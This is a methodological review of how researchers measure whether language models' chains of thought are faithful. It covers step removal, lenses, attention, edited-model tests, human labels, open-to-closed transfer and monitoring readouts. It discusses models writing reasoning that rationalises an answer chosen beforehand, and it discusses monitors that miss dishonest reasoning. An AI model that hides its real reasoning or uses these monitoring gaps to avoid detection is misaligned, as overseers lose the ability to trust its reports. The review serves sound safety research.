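Agreement has to be checked example by example, because averages can agree when individual cases don't. If step removal and a lens each mark 50 of 100 chains as unused, they could have marked the same 50 chains or had none in common. Researchers should also fix their prediction in advance, because they can usually find some way to explain a result as support after seeing it.

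How much a result supports the verdict is a matter of probability. Suppose a marker, such as the answer being readable in the first line, appears in 80% of chains whose steps the model doesn't use and 60% of chains whose steps it does use. If both kinds of chain are equally common, then

P(unused | marker) = 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.57

The marker is very common in chains whose steps the model doesn't use, but seeing it raises the probability that a chain is unused only from 50% to 57%. If the marker appeared in only 5% of used chains, that probability would rise to 94%. Researchers therefore have to measure how often the marker appears in used chains, which is difficult because they need chains they already know the model uses.

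Eight independent markers of this strength would together raise the probability to about 91%, but readouts of the same vector are far from independent. In the study by Li and colleagues, the tuned lens agrees almost perfectly with the logit lens. This agreement helps to rule out a fault in the lens, but it adds almost no new evidence about whether the model uses its reasoning.

### Attention gaps beside step removal

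Basu and Chakraborty offer their shuffled-reasoning control as internal evidence to accompany step removal. The gap is how much more attention to the reasoning falls across the layers when the sentences are in their original order. Here are their results for the two tasks that allow a comparison:

| Task | Gap, R1-Qwen-7B | Necessity, R1-32B | Gap, Qwen3-0.6B | Necessity, average of six small models |
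|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 19 points | 39.8% | 3 points | 8% |
| Maths | 7 points | 91.3% | 0 points | 55% |

The two measures rank the tasks in opposite orders, with a larger gap on sentiment and much higher necessity on maths. Qwen3-8B also had a larger gap on sentiment (11 points) than on maths (7 points).

The results that appear to disagree come from different models. Basu and Chakraborty refer to "DeepSeek-R1" in both cases, but they measured attention in the 7-billion-parameter distilled model and removed reasoning steps in tests of the 32- and 70-billion-parameter ones. They also credit Qwen3-0.6B with the 55% necessity on maths, but that figure is an average for models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, which excludes it. The table therefore can't confirm the behavioural results or count against them.

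Even matched models would not have settled much, because Basu and Chakraborty can explain any combination of necessity and gap. Qwen3-0.6B shows high necessity with no gap, which they explain by saying that it relies on the position of its reasoning rather than the content. For Qwen3-8B, which shows low necessity with a large gap, they say that the model reads its reasoning even when the reasoning is decorative.

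Their logit lens result also conflicts with their necessity result. They count R1's reasoning on GSM8K as genuine because its necessity is high. On the same dataset, they take the smallest R1 model's stable prediction at layer 7 as a sign that its reasoning rationalises an answer it already has. Both could be true of models of such different sizes, but then neither result supports the other.

A behavioural shuffle test, which checks whether the answer changes when the sentences are in random order, is a natural comparison for the attention gap. Basu and Chakraborty ran this test on many of their models but not on the R1 models. They ran it on GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights are public, but didn't measure that model's attention. Measuring the attention gap and running the behavioural test on the same model would be an easy improvement.

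Other studies make better-matched comparisons. Bogdan and colleagues measured attention and influence in the same 20 solutions and found that the two were only weakly related. In Kang and colleagues' study of written sums, behavioural tests indicated that gpt-oss-20b made little use of its steps, but fixing the attention weights overturned that conclusion.

### Two comparisons of the agreement score

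Li and colleagues define an agreement score as the share of steps at which the lens and the text match on whether the answer has appeared. They compared it with two other measures, one of which is the early commitment rate, the share of chains in which the lens probability passes the threshold by the midpoint. The rank correlation between the agreement score and the early commitment rate was 0.05 across 56 combinations of models and problem sets.

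They liken early commitment to Lanham and colleagues' early answering test. However, they calculated it from the same lens readings as the agreement score, so this is a comparison between two internal measures. The definitions also make a low correlation unsurprising, as four invented ten-step chains show:

| Lens commits at step | Text first contains the answer at step | Early commitment? | Agreement score |
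|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | yes | 1.0 |
| 2 | 10 | yes | 0.2 |
| 9 | 9 | no | 1.0 |
| 9 | 1 | no | 0.2 |

The correlation here is exactly zero. Li and colleagues conclude that the agreement score captures information that early-answering measures miss. That may be true, but a score made of random noise would also have a correlation near zero, so other evidence is needed to show that the score is informative.

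The other comparison, which does involve behaviour, is the correlation of −0.42 between the agreement score and the benefit of reasoning. This correlation depends on ProsQA. Li and colleagues also found a negative correlation within each of the five models, from −0.52 to −0.39. But each of those figures includes ProsQA, so the same outlier may largely explain all five. A rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme values, was −0.25 and not statistically significant.

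It is also unclear whether a negative or a positive correlation should have counted as confirmation. Li and colleagues see the negative correlation as a tension between usefulness and oversight, since reasoning would be least informative where it helps most. A positive correlation would have been just as natural to explain, because a model's text might match its computation more closely when the model needs the text.

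### Use, timing and disclosure

Two measures can disagree without either being wrong, because they may assess different things. Step removal and patching test whether the answer depends on the reasoning. Lenses and probes applied along the chain test when the answer becomes readable. The hint test checks whether the text mentions something that influenced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava describe it as a useful measure of reporting that shouldn't be treated as a measure of faithfulness.

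A model could work out 18 in the egg problem before writing anything, then write the steps anyway and copy 18 from the last line. A probe would detect the answer early, and changing the last line would still change the answer. Cox and colleagues' anachronism task came close to this, as its answers could be read in advance but were easy to overturn. GPT-OSS-120B showed a different combination of results. It usually disclosed hints, but its answers rarely depended on any particular step.

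If early timing and low use can occur separately, finding both in one model doesn't make one evidence for the other until someone shows that they usually occur together. Researchers can't count agreement between internal measures and behavioural tests as confirmation while dismissing disagreement as a difference in what they measure.

### Edited models as known cases

To find out which measures work, researchers need cases where they already know whether an explanation is faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such cases by editing facts in a model. In one example, they edited one version of the model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both versions should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful for the first version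 and unfaithful for the second.

They call their criterion causal diagnosticity. For a measure F, it is the share of pairs in which the faithful explanation gets the higher score:

D(F) = (number of pairs with F(faithful) > F(unfaithful)) / (number of pairs)

They evaluated seven measures on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the main experiments, they put the edits in the prompt and supplied ready-made explanations. These are the results for Lanham and colleagues' four tests, which Zaman and Srivastava scored by the change in the answer's probability:

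| Test | Checking facts: Qwen | Gemma | Counting objects: Qwen | Gemma | Combining facts: Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Added mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 | 0.510 | 0.535 |

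Guessing would score 0.5, and none of the seven measures beat it consistently. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above 0.5 for both models on all four tasks, and significantly so in five of the eight cases. On questions that combine facts, no measure was significantly better than guessing.

The filler-token test identified the faithful explanation in 82% of the fact-checking pairs for Qwen but only 28% for Gemma. The test replaces both explanations with dots, so its result depends mostly on which explanation makes the model more confident in its answer. For Gemma, this was usually the unfaithful explanation.

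The known answers are less certain on the fourth task, analogies. Zaman and Srivastava checked their edits by testing whether the faithful explanation was more predictable to the edited model than the unfaithful one. It almost always was for fact-checking, but for analogies it was more predictable in fewer than half of the pairs. The edits probably failed to override well-known facts about capital cities, so low scores on that task may be weak evidence against the measures.

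Yes-or-no versions of the tests did much worse. For Qwen, the filler-token test's score on fact-checking fell from 0.824 to 0.008. Most of this drop probably comes from ties, which count as failures. Two explanations tie, for example, when the dots change the answer for neither. A yes-or-no test that passed a random 5% of explanations would score only about 0.05, so 0.5 is the wrong baseline. The result still shows that yes-or-no verdicts seldom separate a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. This is a concern for step necessity, which averages such verdicts.

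Matching an edited fact is also a narrow form of faithfulness, particularly when the model didn't write the explanation. None of the seven measures uses the residual stream or attention weights, so the study doesn't show how well a logit lens would do. Edited models would be a good test of one because the expected result is clear in advance. "Researcher" should appear in the middle layers of one version and "lawyer" in those of the other. The edit would have to be in the weights, as in one of Zaman and Srivastava's additional experiments, since a lens might pick up a word simply because it is in the prompt.

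### Human labels and text-only judges

Another approach is to compare each measure with human judgments. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two specialists label 1,183 chains of thought from four models on logic, maths, biology and common misconceptions. The specialists labelled 389 unfaithful because the steps seemed to justify an answer chosen beforehand or didn't properly connect the question to the answer. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step.

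Shen and colleagues then tested eleven ways of detecting the unfaithful chains. Averaging their F1 scores for the two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, over the four subjects gives these results for a selection of the methods:

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| A language model judges the whole chain | 72 |
| A language model judges each step | 64 |
| Added mistakes | 52 |
| Answer tracing (uses output probabilities) | 47 |
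| Early answering | 45 |
| Random guessing | 40 |
| Information gain (uses output probabilities) | 38 |
| Removing steps | 37 |

About a third of the chains were unfaithful by these labels, so a detector that flagged every chain would score about 50. Only the judges clearly beat that score, and removing steps did slightly worse than guessing.

On this evidence, reading the text works far better than any other method. But the specialists also worked from the text, so the comparison favours judges that look for the same signs. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. If a chain skips a step, the model may have skipped it too, which would make the chain faithful. The labels also track correctness, since the specialists called 52% of chains with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with right answers. Shen and colleagues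 leave it to future work to check whether the visible signs match the model's computation.

The judges did worse on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Shen and colleagues suggest this is because stronger models write more deceptively plausible chains. Some of the drop probably comes from the metric, since F1 tends to fall when the cases to be found are rarer. On the maths problems, random guessing scored an F1 of 37 to 41 for the open models and 10 to 14 for the other two.

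In an earlier study, *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) planted wrong numbers in maths solutions and labelled the models' recoveries by hand, because they couldn't build an accurate automatic annotator. They called a recovery faithful if the model pointed out the error and unfaithful if it reached the right answer without mentioning it. All three models recovered more often when the planted number was too high by 101 than when it was too high by 1. The larger error led to more faithful recoveries and fewer unfaithful ones in GPT-4, but to many more unfaithful recoveries and slightly fewer faithful ones in Claude 3 Opus.

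Yee and colleagues infer that different mechanisms produce silent and open recovery from errors. A single mechanism could also explain GPT-4's results, if weak signs of an error lead to a silent correction and strong signs to an open one, but Claude's results are harder to explain that way. An internal test suits this question because researchers could check whether the same attention heads and layers respond to the error before both kinds of recovery.

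Li and colleagues argue that people and models reading only the text miss what internal readings show. Three language models classified 300 chains by type of mismatch, and their majority label agreed with the lens-based detectors' label for only 24% of them. Guessing would agree 20% of the time if the detectors' labels were spread evenly over the five types.

This is weak evidence that the judges were fooled. They chose "premature convergence" for 82% of chains, a label meaning that the model settled on its answer at least two steps before the text stated it. That agrees with Li and colleagues' main claim. The judges also gave each chain one label, whereas the detectors label individual steps. The judges saw summaries of the internal readings too, so they weren't judging from the text alone.

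A fairer comparison tests internal measures and a reader of the text on something researchers can check without judging faithfulness, such as the model's final answer. Internal measures can predict that answer better than a reader can, as Boppana and colleagues' probe did on DeepSeek-R1's easier questions. No similar comparison has shown that internal measures are better at detecting unfaithful reasoning.

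### From open models to closed ones

Many widely used models are closed, so outsiders can only hope that findings from open models carry over. Chlenski and colleagues tested this with eleven Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini models. Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage to read. They measured how strongly a model favoured one answer by its log-odds, the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. Then they deleted one sentence at a time:

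attribution = log-odds with the sentence − log-odds without it

A sentence's attribution is the drop in log-odds when that sentence is deleted, so a fall from 2.0 to 0.5 gives an attribution of 1.5. Agreement between models was measured by r², the share of the variation in one model's values explained by a straight-line fit from the other model's values. Between open and closed models, the median r² was 0.67 for the log-odds but only 0.40 for the attributions, so models that gave similar answers often relied on different sentences.

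Much of the agreement on answers comes from both models being right. Over all model pairs, median agreement was 0.72 for log-odds and 0.45 for attributions. On questions whose correct answer was yes, the medians were 0.50 and 0.43, so most of the difference between the two measures disappeared. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered the agreement on attributions to 0.17.

Attention patterns were very similar across the open models, with a median r² of 0.90. Some of this similarity may reflect sentence length, because longer sentences tend to collect more attention in any model. However, an open model's average attention typically explained only about 0.1% of the variation in a closed model's attributions. An attention pattern shared by several open models is therefore a poor reason to expect the same causes in a closed one.

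On some questions, an open model predicts another model's behaviour better than the averages suggest. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B to predict which sentence in the passage influenced GPT-4o most. In the third of questions where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple word-overlap method and 29% for guessing. On the other questions, Qwen was right 47% of the time.

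The study used classification tasks without written reasoning and left out Claude and GPT-5 models because they don't provide log-probabilities. If a closed model provides them, researchers could apply the same deletion method directly to its reasoning steps. An open substitute is most useful for lens, attention and patching studies, but outsiders cannot check whether those results hold inside the closed model.

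### Readouts in monitoring

Developers can take both internal and behavioural measurements of their own models. Anthropic says it has techniques that describe a model's inner workings in plain language, making it easier to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning. One of these, the natural language autoencoder, trains Claude to translate its internal states into readable text.

Even an imperfect readout can be useful for choosing which responses to review. Suppose one response in 1,000 involves dishonest reasoning, and the readout flags 90% of those responses and 1% of the rest. Only about 8% of the flagged responses would be dishonest, so a flag alone would not be enough to conclude that a response is dishonest. But reviewers who read only flagged responses would find about one dishonest response in every 12, compared with one in every 1,000 if they chose responses at random. They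 would miss the 10% of dishonest responses that the readout did not flag.

A readout in fluent English can be plausible but wrong, just as a chain of thought can, so it needs its own tests on cases where the cause of the answer is known. A developer could add a hint to prompts, select the responses where the hint changed the answer but the chain of thought never mentioned it, and count how often the readout mentions it. The same count on prompts without the hint would give the false-alarm rate.
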